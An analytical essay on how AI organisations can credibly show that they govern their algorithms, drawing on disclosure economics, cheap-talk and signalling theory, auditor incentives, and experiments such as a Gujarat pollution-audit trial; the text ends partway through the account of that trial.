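# Whether AI organisations can credibly demonstrate that they govern their algorithms

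## What an AI organisation has to show, and what makes evidence credible

Algorithm governance is the set of rules, people, controls and decisions by which an organisation directs its algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems and limits the harm they do. These organisations range from employers that use software to rank job applicants to frontier AI companies, which develop general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Many publish principles. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) put the number at more than 80 in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders can rarely check whether an organisation acts on its principles. Brundage and colleagues framed this as a problem of "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. A developer's promise to follow a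 stated data protocol meets that definition, but it is much harder to say what would refute a promise to act in society's interests.

### Policy, practice and effect

An organisation that says it governs its algorithms well may mean that it has a policy, that its staff follow the policy, or that the policy works. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A retailer might, for example, score job applicants by algorithm and pass only the highest scorers to a human recruiter. Its policy might be to test the tool for bias every quarter and withdraw it if one group of applicants gets through at a much lower rate than another. To show that the policy exists, the retailer need only produce a dated document naming the person responsible. To show that staff follow it, the retailer needs each quarter's test records, proof that the tests covered the version of the tool then in use, and some record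 of what people did after a bad result. To show that the policy works, it needs pass rates for comparable applicants from different groups and data on whether high scorers do the job better, since a tool can treat every group alike and still choose at random.

The frontier counterpart is a developer that promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing it. The policy is usually a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Evidence of practice would include test logs that predate the release and match the released version, and a record of a decision in which a bad result could have delayed the launch. Effect is harder to establish. Someone has to show that the tests would have caught a dangerous capability if the model had one,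 and that the safeguards hold against determined attempts to get past them. The absence of a disaster proves little, because even a badly tested model will usually get through its first months without one.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, draw a similar line between practice and effect. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company keeps to its safety framework. An adequacy review concerns whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are enough to mitigate the risks. They also sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers:

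- structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which record how a company intends to govern itself;
- procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails;
- operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs in which the reviewer traces a workflow from start to finish;
- technical sources, such as system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests.

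Structural sources can show little more than that a policy exists. Evidence of practice comes mainly from procedural and operational sources, and evidence of effect has to come from technical ones. These pairings are approximate, because technical sources can also provide evidence of practice. For example, a system log can confirm that staff ran a test on the day they said they did.

Good evidence for one claim does not establish another. The retailer's staff might test faithfully for bias between men and women without noticing that the tool screens out applicants with disabilities. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers only the cord is not enough, because it leaves out the heating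 element.

### Who relies on the evidence, and for what

An external stakeholder is anyone outside the organisation who relies on its algorithms or feels their effects. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* also counts people who simply have an interest in how a firm deploys its products. They face quite different decisions:

- A job applicant must decide whether to apply, and whether to contest a rejection.
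- A customer, such as a retailer that buys its hiring tool from a vendor, must decide whether to buy the system and whether to go on using it.
- A regulator must decide which companies to investigate and which to penalise.
- An investor must decide whether to put money in, and at what price.
- An insurer must decide whether to offer cover, at what premium and with what exclusions.
- Members of the public, who may never use a frontier model and still bear some of its risks, must decide what rules to demand from their governments.

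Rival developers also need evidence. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a developer can verify that its competitors follow best practices and do not cut corners. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed, so a mistaken belief about a rival can lower a company's own standard. They add that, within companies, board members and senior managers often cannot see whether the people who implement a safety framework are following it.

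The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. An investor can spread money over many companies and survive some misplaced trust, but a regulator who allows the release of a dangerous model may be unable to recall it. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels instead of a single standard for every purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier company gives.

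### Who produces it

The usual way to classify evidence by who produced it comes from product testing. In NIST's terms, the first party is the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both and has no interest in their transactions. When the vendor of a hiring tool tests it for bias, the result is first-party evidence. A test by a retailer before it buys the tool is second-party evidence, and a test by a laboratory with nothing to gain from the sale is third-party evidence.

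Writers on AI audits use terms such as "third-party" and "external" inconsistently, so readers can misunderstand the label on an audit report. In 2018 Facebook hired a non-profit organisation, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a third-party audit. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), it would be a second-party audit, because the auditor had a contract with the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) would call it "external", and keeps "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

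It is therefore more useful to know who chose the auditor, who pays, who set the scope and who controls publication than to know the label. Raji and colleagues warn that a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work by managing how the results are released. Their example is HireVue, a seller of hiring software that brought in the consultancy ORCAA. Under NIST's strict test, an auditor who hopes for a repeat contract from the company is not fully a third party, because that auditor has some interest in the result.

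Publishing information is also different from having someone confirm it. Brundage and colleagues (2020) define transparency as making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. A retailer that posts its pass rates online is transparent, but the figures are unverified until someone recomputes them from the applicants' records. An auditor can also verify the figures under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. New York City has required both transparency and verification since July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers must have their hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and post the report publicly.

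A statement that a company makes about itself and whose content it controls is a self-report, however detailed. Brundage and colleagues (2026) observe that public information about frontier systems rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Assurance requires someone other than the claim's author to examine evidence and reach a conclusion meant for others to rely on. One way to do this is through an audit, a systematic examination against stated claims or standards that ends in a reported result. A test alone does not provide assurance. Carnahan and Phelps treat testing as a source of information, and attestation as the separate step in which someone declares, based on that information, that the object tested meets the requirements.

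### Measuring credibility

Evidence is credible when it is much likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

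Suppose an outsider gives a company a 50% chance of being well governed, as if it were picked at random from 100 well-governed and 100 badly governed companies. All the figures here are illustrative. If 95 of the good companies and 90 of the bad ones publish a governance framework, 95 of the 185 that publish are good, or about 51%, so publishing a framework is almost no evidence of good governance. If 90 of the good companies and 30 of the bad ones pass an audit, 90 of the 120 that pass are good, and the outsider's estimate for a company that passes rises to 75%. If the auditor is lenient and 80 of the bad companies pass instead of 30, that estimate is only about 53%.

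| Evidence | Good companies that produce it | Bad companies that produce it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Pass from a strict auditor | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Pass from a lenient auditor | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |

Good companies pass equally often in the last two rows, but their pass loses nearly all its value as evidence in the last row because the auditor passes more of the bad companies. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of auditor did the work, and thinks the two equally likely, would put the chance that a passing company is good at about 62%.

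On the same figures, 5 of the 15 companies that publish no framework are good, so not publishing lowers the probability that a company is well governed to 33%. This is a far larger change than the increase from publishing. Failing the strict audit lowers the probability further, to 12.5%, because 10 good companies and 70 bad ones fail. Passing a second, equally strict audit would raise it from 75% to 90% if the two auditors make their mistakes independently. If both auditors rely on the same documents from the company, the second pass may add very little.

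Cen and Alur reach a compatible view from statistics and law. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption, such as that the company complies, and puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The test can wrongly fail a good company or wrongly pass a bad one, and the likelihood ratio of a pass depends on both error rates. The strict auditor in the example fails 10% of good companies, so it passes the other 90%. It also passes 30% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 divided by 30, or 3.

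The ratio depends on the claim being tested. A published framework is close to conclusive evidence that the framework exists, but almost no evidence that it works. Vague wording also weakens evidence of what a company does in practice. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. The company complies whether it consults ten experts or none, so a finding that it complied has a ratio of 1 as evidence that it consulted any.

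Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors can be lenient because they want to keep large clients, and this pressure is strongest on a small firm that draws much of its revenue from one developer. They also note that companies tend to seek out auditors with a high reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs by not being lenient.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Much of the evidence with a high likelihood ratio is confidential, takes expertise to interpret, and is held by the party being judged. Each of these problems would be manageable alone. A rejected applicant sees only their own decision, because other applicants' scores are personal data and the vendor's model is a trade secret. Even full access might not help much. An independent report published by the UK government notes that AI systems are often too complex for affected people to understand what caused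 a decision. Secrecy is easier to justify for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues (2026) note that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, because publishing those details could help the people they want to stop. Some of the most dangerous systems may also run only inside the company that developed them, where the public cannot try them.

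Outsiders can learn something about a system by testing it themselves. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them submit queries they choose and observe the responses without seeing the system's inner workings. An auditor could send the retailer's tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. This would give direct evidence of effect, which the company would have little opportunity to slant. But querying a model cannot reveal what its developers intended or whether they follow best practices, so the claim about practice would remain unsettled.

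An auditor needs access inside the company, and the company controls what the auditor sees there. If a retailer presents records for five hiring tools, the auditor needs a way to know that there isn't a sixth. Brundage and colleagues (2026) call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core challenge for audits at high levels of assurance. Employees may disclose what the records omit, but Homewood and colleagues expect some to hold back because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the product's success. The findings also go out of date quickly, since a company can change a model within days of the audit.

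Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, which announced a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI companies, describes the task as protecting sensitive information while giving third parties very high confidence that developers are managing the risks. Brundage has a stake in auditing as a solution, but the description of the problem holds regardless. An expert working under a confidentiality agreement can examine the sensitive information and supply the skill that third parties lack. The applicant, the insurer and the regulator must then trust the expert, even though they cannot see the expert's working papers and the company may be paying the expert's fee.

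## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and audits

An outsider who cannot inspect a company has to judge it by what it chooses to show. Economists have modelled this situation since the 1970s, mostly for buyers and sellers or managers and investors. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the work on direct communication into models of verifiable disclosure, in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk, in which it can say anything without penalty. AI companies communicate in both ways, publishing test results that someone could in principle check as well as uncheckable statements about their values.

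The worked examples below share one setting. Every company has a quality of governance between 0 and 100, with equal numbers of companies at every level. Outsiders cannot observe this quality, so they rate each company at the average quality of all the companies that behave as it does. Each company wants the highest rating it can get.

### When evidence is free and checkable

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could hide poor quality by saying nothing. Grossman assumed that the seller knows the quality, that stating it costs nothing, that anyone can check the statement for free, and that nobody lies. Under these assumptions, the seller cannot hide poor quality. Grossman's example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers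 conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose no company publishes evidence about its governance, so outsiders rate every company at 50 out of 100. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The rating for silent companies falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only companies below 1 are still silent. Even a company at 8 publishes, because outsiders would otherwise rate it lower. If AI companies met Grossman's assumptions, compulsory disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

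Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable data. Milgrom acknowledges the weak premise that the buyer can verify both the data and the salesman's claim to have reported everything. In AI audits, verifying that claim is the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe.

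Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This assumption protects a buyer who knows how many facts there are, but outsiders rarely know how many tests an AI company ran. If a mediocre company's test scores fall anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability, its best score from nine tests will average 90. An outsider who sees only a score of 90 cannot tell whether it is a mediocre company's best of nine or an excellent company's only result.

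How well the unravelling models fit therefore depends on the claim. They fit a retailer's pass rates for job applicants quite well, because the retailer has the records and can easily compute the rates, and a customer or regulator who knows which rates to expect will notice if one is missing. They fit a developer's claim to have a dangerous capability under control much less well. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements, on the grounds that they learn about their firms from documents such as budgets. AI developers have comparable documents in their test logs, but a log is only as informative as the test it records. Some claims are also too vague to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a promise to develop AI responsibly is similarly vague.

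For qualities that are too costly to describe or verify, Grossman suggests a warranty tied to something buyers can observe. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but all can see whether it breaks down. Grossman shows that risk-averse buyers will interpret anything less than full cover as an attempt to mislead them. The vendor of a hiring tool could promise to pay the retailer's costs if a court finds that the tool discriminates. But Grossman's result holds only if the chance of a breakdown depends on the seller's quality alone, and a retailer can make a fair tool discriminate by using it badly. A frontier developer has a larger problem, because the worst harms could cost more than the company owns and fall on people who never bought anything from it.

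### Why companies stay silent

Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive. Verrecchia's 1983 model gives disclosure a fixed cost, c, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the general equations. Suppose that companies above some threshold T publish and the rest do not. The silent companies lie between 0 and T, so outsiders rate them at T/2. A company exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing, which gives it a rating of T minus the cost, and staying silent:

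T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

If publishing costs 10, every company worth less than 20 stays silent. If it costs 30, every company worth less than 60 stays silent, and if it costs 50 or more, no company publishes. Outsiders still value silent companies correctly on average, at 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. But when publishing costs 30, they cannot tell a company worth 58 from one worth 2.

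Smith points out that disclosure does not change the average rating in this model, so the money companies spend on it is a pure loss to them. When publishing costs 10, 80 of every 100 companies pay to do it, and the average rating is 50, the same as if none did. Companies would therefore prefer to commit in advance to publishing nothing. This is one reason to expect an industry to resist disclosure rules even if most companies in it have good news to report.

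AI companies spend almost nothing to post a document, but what other people do with it can seriously harm them. A detailed account of a safety test may reveal how a model works, and a rival can copy a safeguard once it knows the design. Smith's lecture distinguishes news that hurts competitors from news that helps them. A vendor whose hiring tool does well in a bias test has a strong reason to publish the result, because doing so takes sales from other vendors. A developer that explains how it built an effective safeguard helps its rivals catch up, so it has a reason to keep quiet, even though the public would benefit if every developer had the safeguard.

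Written findings can also create legal liability, which is not a fixed cost because it falls mainly on companies with bad results. Suppose that publishing costs nothing for a company at 30 or above, but that a company below 30 would give its opponents evidence worth 30 points in court. Then only companies at 30 or above publish, so liability suppresses the findings that outsiders most need to see.

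The model's weakest assumption is that outsiders know how much disclosure would cost a developer. A regulator usually cannot tell whether a developer is protecting a real trade secret or using secrecy as an excuse. If the regulator overestimates the cost, it will be too lenient with companies that do not disclose.

### Companies with nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information that is not a trade secret. Smith presents the best-known answer, which is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Companies with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no results.

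Take 200 companies, of which 100 have evidence of their quality and 100 do not. The 100 without evidence are silent and average 50. Of the 100 with evidence, those below a threshold T also stay silent. There are T of them, with an average of T/2. The average quality of all the silent companies is therefore:

(100 × 50 + T × T/2) ÷ (100 + T)

A company at the threshold is indifferent between showing its evidence and accepting this average, so the average must equal T. This gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41.4. About 141 companies stay silent, and about 41 of them are hiding a poor result. A company with evidence that it is a 5 is rated about 41 if it stays silent.

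The threshold below which companies withhold their evidence falls quite slowly as more companies have evidence. If nine companies in ten have it, the threshold is still 24.

This model probably describes frontier AI better than the others do. Developers have no reliable measurements of some of the most important risks, so outsiders can easily believe that a developer has nothing to publish. The model does not describe an employer well if that employer could calculate its pass rates from its own files in an afternoon. Smith makes a similar objection about company earnings, since it is hard to imagine a manager having no useful information about them.

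Dye's model takes the share of companies with evidence as given, but companies can choose whether to look. If written findings create liability, a cautious legal department may advise against running the test. When companies follow that advice, those that ran the test and disliked the result can more easily pass as untested. If the share with evidence drops from nine-tenths to half, the disclosure threshold rises from 24 to 41. A legal duty to run specified tests would counter this effect even if the results stayed confidential, because a company could no longer plausibly claim to have no results.

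*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts Verrecchia's 1990 finding that, when disclosure has a fixed cost, the threshold for disclosing falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a company more harm. On this reasoning, more accurate tests for dangerous capabilities would also lead to more voluntary disclosure without any change in the law.

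Outside news can also expose what a company has been holding back. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider a case where investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared. Investors can then infer that the managers had the information all along. Similarly, if a journalist reported that a vendor's tool screens out applicants with disabilities, the vendor might produce a year-old test showing a smaller gap than the journalist reported. This would defend the tool but reveal that the vendor had known about the gap for a year.

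### An audience that does not notice silence

So far outsiders have drawn the right conclusion from silence, given what they know. Suppose instead that they treat a silent company as average and rate it at 50. A company gains by publishing only if its evidence puts it above 50, so every company below 50 stays silent. Those companies average 25, so outsiders overrate them by 25 points on average.

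A partly naive audience has a smaller effect. Suppose a fraction n of outsiders rates silence at 50 and the rest rate it correctly at T/2, where T is the threshold below which companies stay silent. A company at the threshold that cares about its average rating is indifferent between disclosure and silence, so T = 50n + (1 − n)T/2, which gives T = 100n/(1 + n). The threshold is 33 if half the audience is naive and about 9 if a tenth is.

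| Situation | Companies that stay silent | Rating for silence | True average of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is free, checkable and known to exist | Practically none | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | Those below 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Publishing costs 30 | Those below 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Half the companies have no evidence | Those without evidence, and those with evidence below 41 | 41 | 41 |
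| The audience takes silence as average | Those below 50 | 50 | 25 |

An insurer that compares dozens of applications will notice that one AI company has left out its test results, but a job applicant is unlikely to know that such results exist. The laboratory and field evidence on how people interpret silence is therefore relevant to whether publicity alone can discipline an AI company.

### What a company gains by publishing

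The cost model leaves out any benefit from disclosure beyond a better rating. A company that publishes may also win customers who need the documents for their own compliance, attract staff who care about safety, and find regulators more sympathetic. If these advantages are worth b, the threshold becomes T = 2(c − b). With a cost of 30 and a benefit of 20, only companies below 20 stay silent, compared with those below 60 without the benefit. Once the benefit equals the cost, every company publishes.

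Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news voluntarily, which the simple models cannot explain. They may fear litigation if they delay, or they may want a reputation for being forthcoming so that people will believe them on other occasions. A frontier developer that expects to deal with the same regulators for years has a similar reason to report an embarrassing test result early. A small vendor that hopes to sell itself within a year has less to gain from candour.

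Disclosure by one company may also lead its competitors to disclose. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. Dye's earlier model suggests why this might happen in AI. When one developer publishes results for a new kind of test, outsiders learn that the test is feasible and become more suspicious of developers that have published nothing. Competition can also delay disclosure, because a developer may wait in the hope that a rival will take on the burden of going first.

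### Statements that nobody can check

Much of what companies say about governance falls outside these models because nobody can verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to explain when such statements are believable. Sally knows her own ability, but her prospective employer does not. In one version, she would prefer a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. In another, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability. The employer then learns nothing from her claim to be able, because she would make it in either case.

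Well-governed and badly governed companies both want outsiders to believe that they take safety seriously, so both are equally likely to say so. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help outsiders distinguish between the two. A vendor's private warning to a retailer that its tool is unsuitable for senior posts is more credible. Both want to avoid a failed appointment and the complaint that would follow, so the retailer has good reason to believe the warning even though it cannot check it.

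Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who wants to exaggerate somewhat. They proved that the speaker will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

Suppose that governance is scored from 0 to 100 and each company wants outsiders to overrate it by exactly 10 points, perhaps because a bigger exaggeration would bring in customers whose demands it could not meet. Exact scores are not credible, since outsiders would subtract 10 and companies would respond by adding more. But two vague labels can work. Companies below 30 call their governance "basic" and companies above 30 call it "advanced". Outsiders take these labels to mean 15 and 65, the middle of each range. A company at 30 wants a rating of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65,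 so it does not care which label it uses. A company at 25 wants a rating of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly chooses "basic".

The labels become less informative as the temptation to exaggerate grows, and they carry no information once companies want outsiders to overrate them by 25 points or more. AI companies competing for investment and customers are probably well past that point in their public statements. They may be nearer to the intermediate case in confidential talks with a regulator that can hold them to their claims.

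Even a believable statement can be ignored. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the message does not depend on the sender's type and the receiver ignores it. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, but it is a realistic danger for AI principles. If the public has learned to ignore these principles, a company has little reason to write them carefully.

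### Signals that cost bad companies more

A company can make a claim more credible by doing something that a worse company would find too expensive. Spence's 1973 model applied this idea to education. In a version worked through in *Signalling*, employers pay 2 to workers they believe to have low ability and 5.5 to those they believe to have high ability, and education does not make anyone more productive. A worker who passes for able gains 3.5. Education therefore separates the two groups only if it costs able workers less than 3.5 and the others more than 3.5. In general, a signal works when:

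cost to a good company < gain from a good rating < cost to a bad company

High spending alone does not meet this condition. If a governance certificate costs every applicant the same fee, a rich and careless company can buy it as easily as a careful one. The same applies to a large safety team if the company is free to ignore its findings. A company sends a better signal by letting outside testers choose their own tests and publish whatever they find, because the results should be much more damaging for a badly governed company than for a well-governed one. Trade secrets weaken this signal, because outside testing may expose the best developers' most valuable secrets and so harm well-governed companies too.

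Outsiders must also recognise the signal. In the *Signalling* example, if employers see no connection between education and ability, workers of both kinds skip education. Grossman objects that this approach requires buyers to know the statistical relationship between the signal and quality, and requires many sellers on the market at once. Hiring tools might eventually meet both conditions, since many employers use them and researchers could compare certified tools with uncertified ones. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies and, for its most serious risks, hardly any outcomes to compare.

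### Penalties for false statements

The law can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by punishing falsehood. A company that cares only about money will refrain from a false statement if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the statement

If a false claim about safety testing is worth $10 million in extra sales and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, any penalty above $20 million is enough. Audits and whistleblower protections therefore allow smaller penalties to deter false claims. Detection here includes proving that the statement was false, so a vague promise carries almost no legal risk. Companies that face heavy penalties for specific falsehoods may respond by disclosing less or using vaguer language.

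Useful penalties also have an upper limit, because courts sometimes punish companies that tell the truth. If a truthful company has a 1% chance of being punished, and $10 million is at stake, it will stop making true statements once the penalty exceeds $1 billion. In this example, only penalties between $200 million and $1 billion deter false statements without also deterring true ones. If courts could not tell true statements about AI risk from false ones, no penalty would deter only the false ones.

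The formula fits a large, solvent company with a long future better than it fits a start-up, because a penalty beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence. The formula also treats the company as a single person. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may accept a risk that shareholders will bear after the executive has left.

Penalties for concealment work differently from penalties for lying. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) find that firms disclose less good news when they risk litigation for withholding bad news. If outsiders expect a company to report bad news for fear of a lawsuit, they can take silence as a good sign, so a company with good news has less need to publish it. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly when the information is proprietary.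 A rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents might therefore leave outsiders better informed, even if it led companies to publish fewer flattering reports.

### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor can supply what most of these models lack, which is a way to verify the evidence. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A strict report may cost it the client. A lenient report costs it something only if the leniency comes to light. Honesty pays when:

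chance of exposure × profit lost on exposure > chance of losing the client × profit from the client

Suppose an audit firm expects $5 million in future profit from a client, and a critical report would make the client leave with a probability of 60%. Being strict then costs the firm $3 million on average. If one lenient report in ten comes to light, strictness is more profitable only if exposure would cost the firm more than $30 million of other business. A firm that would lose $100 million has ample reason to be strict, but a specialist with $5 million of other business does not, because its expected loss from leniency is only $500,000. Homewood and colleagues describe this pressure on small auditors.

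*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how reputation can discourage sellers from lowering quality. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the mechanism: sellers maintain high quality when they expect future prices to exceed marginal cost, because they want to keep the future profits. The theory concerns sellers of goods, but it also applies to auditors. If competition drives audit fees down to cost, auditors have no future profit to protect and so lose the reputational incentive to maintain quality.

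For reputation to discipline auditors, someone must also discover bad audits. Accounting fraud tends to surface when the company runs out of cash. Poor AI governance can go unnoticed for years, and any harm it causes may be hard to trace to something the auditor missed. Outsiders must also be able to tell strict auditors from lenient ones. A good company will then pay extra for a strict auditor, whose pass is more convincing. If outsiders can't tell the difference, a good company has no reason to pay more, and a bad company will look for the most lenient auditor available.

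Even if auditors are honest, a company may be able to mislead outsiders by choosing which reports they see. In the earlier example, a badly governed company had a 30% chance of passing a strict audit. If it can commission three such audits in confidence and publish the best result, its chance of showing a pass rises to about 66%, assuming the auditors' errors are independent. A well-governed company's chance rises to almost 100%. The likelihood ratio of a published pass therefore falls from 3 to about 1.5. Requiring companies to register each audit before it begins would prevent this.

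The company may also decide what the audit tests. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must by law report the full result. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Out of 100 such defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of those 60 is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all.

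An AI company that sets the scope of its own audit is in a similar position. Suppose that 30 companies in 100 are well governed, and that customers will buy from any company that is at least as likely to be well governed as not. If all 30 well-governed companies pass a test that is just easy enough for 30 of the other 70 to pass too, 60 companies will win customers, twice the number that are well governed. This happens even though no one lies and customers know exactly how easy the test is. The model assumes that the company commits to the test before it knows the result, but a real company can often run the test privately first and adjust the scope. If a regulator or insurer set the scope and the pass mark, the company could not choose an easy test or adjust the scope after a private run.

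## Experiments and surveys on disclosure, auditors and trust

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers reveal what they know because buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people actually make this assumption.

### How people interpret silence

In their laboratory game, a sender privately learns a number and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent, but cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. These conditions are close to ideal for unravelling, because disclosure is free, the evidence is reliable, and the receiver knows that the sender has it.

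A sender gains by hiding a low number only if the receiver then guesses higher than that number. In the experiment, senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, and senders could predict this mistake and profit from it.

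Jin and colleagues found this shortfall in scepticism among players who did not get repeated feedback. Some external stakeholders do get some feedback. For example, an insurer that covers hiring tools for several years can check whether vendors that withheld test results later generated more claims. But a rejected applicant almost never learns what the vendor left out, and even experts get little feedback on frontier models, because the harms that worry them most are rare or have not yet happened.

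The problem may be worse for AI than in the game, since outsiders often do not know whether a company has any evidence to withhold. It may be less severe for regulators and large investors, who can hire specialists to look for what is missing.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI. Pfeuffer showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. People rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate label. This resembles how the naive audience in the previous section treats a silent company as average.

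However, Pfeuffer's result may not show how people interpret a missing label. In the study Pfeuffer set out to replicate, participants rated the unlabelled products before they saw any labels, so they had no reason to think a company had chosen not to display one. The ratings show what people assume when they have no information. Shoppers who saw labels on every rival product might be more suspicious.

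Pfeuffer expects a voluntary pass-or-fail certificate to leave people unsure about products that lack one. Such a product may have failed, or its maker may never have applied, and buyers may assume the second. Similarly, in Dye's model, companies with bad results hide among companies that have no results. A compulsory label with several grades would remove this ambiguity because every product would have to show its grade.

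### The Gujarat trial

If outsiders do not reliably hold a company's silence against it, they depend more on auditors. Raji and colleagues argue that the debate about auditing algorithms has neglected research on audits in other fields. The most informative such study concerns factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants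 paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

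- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

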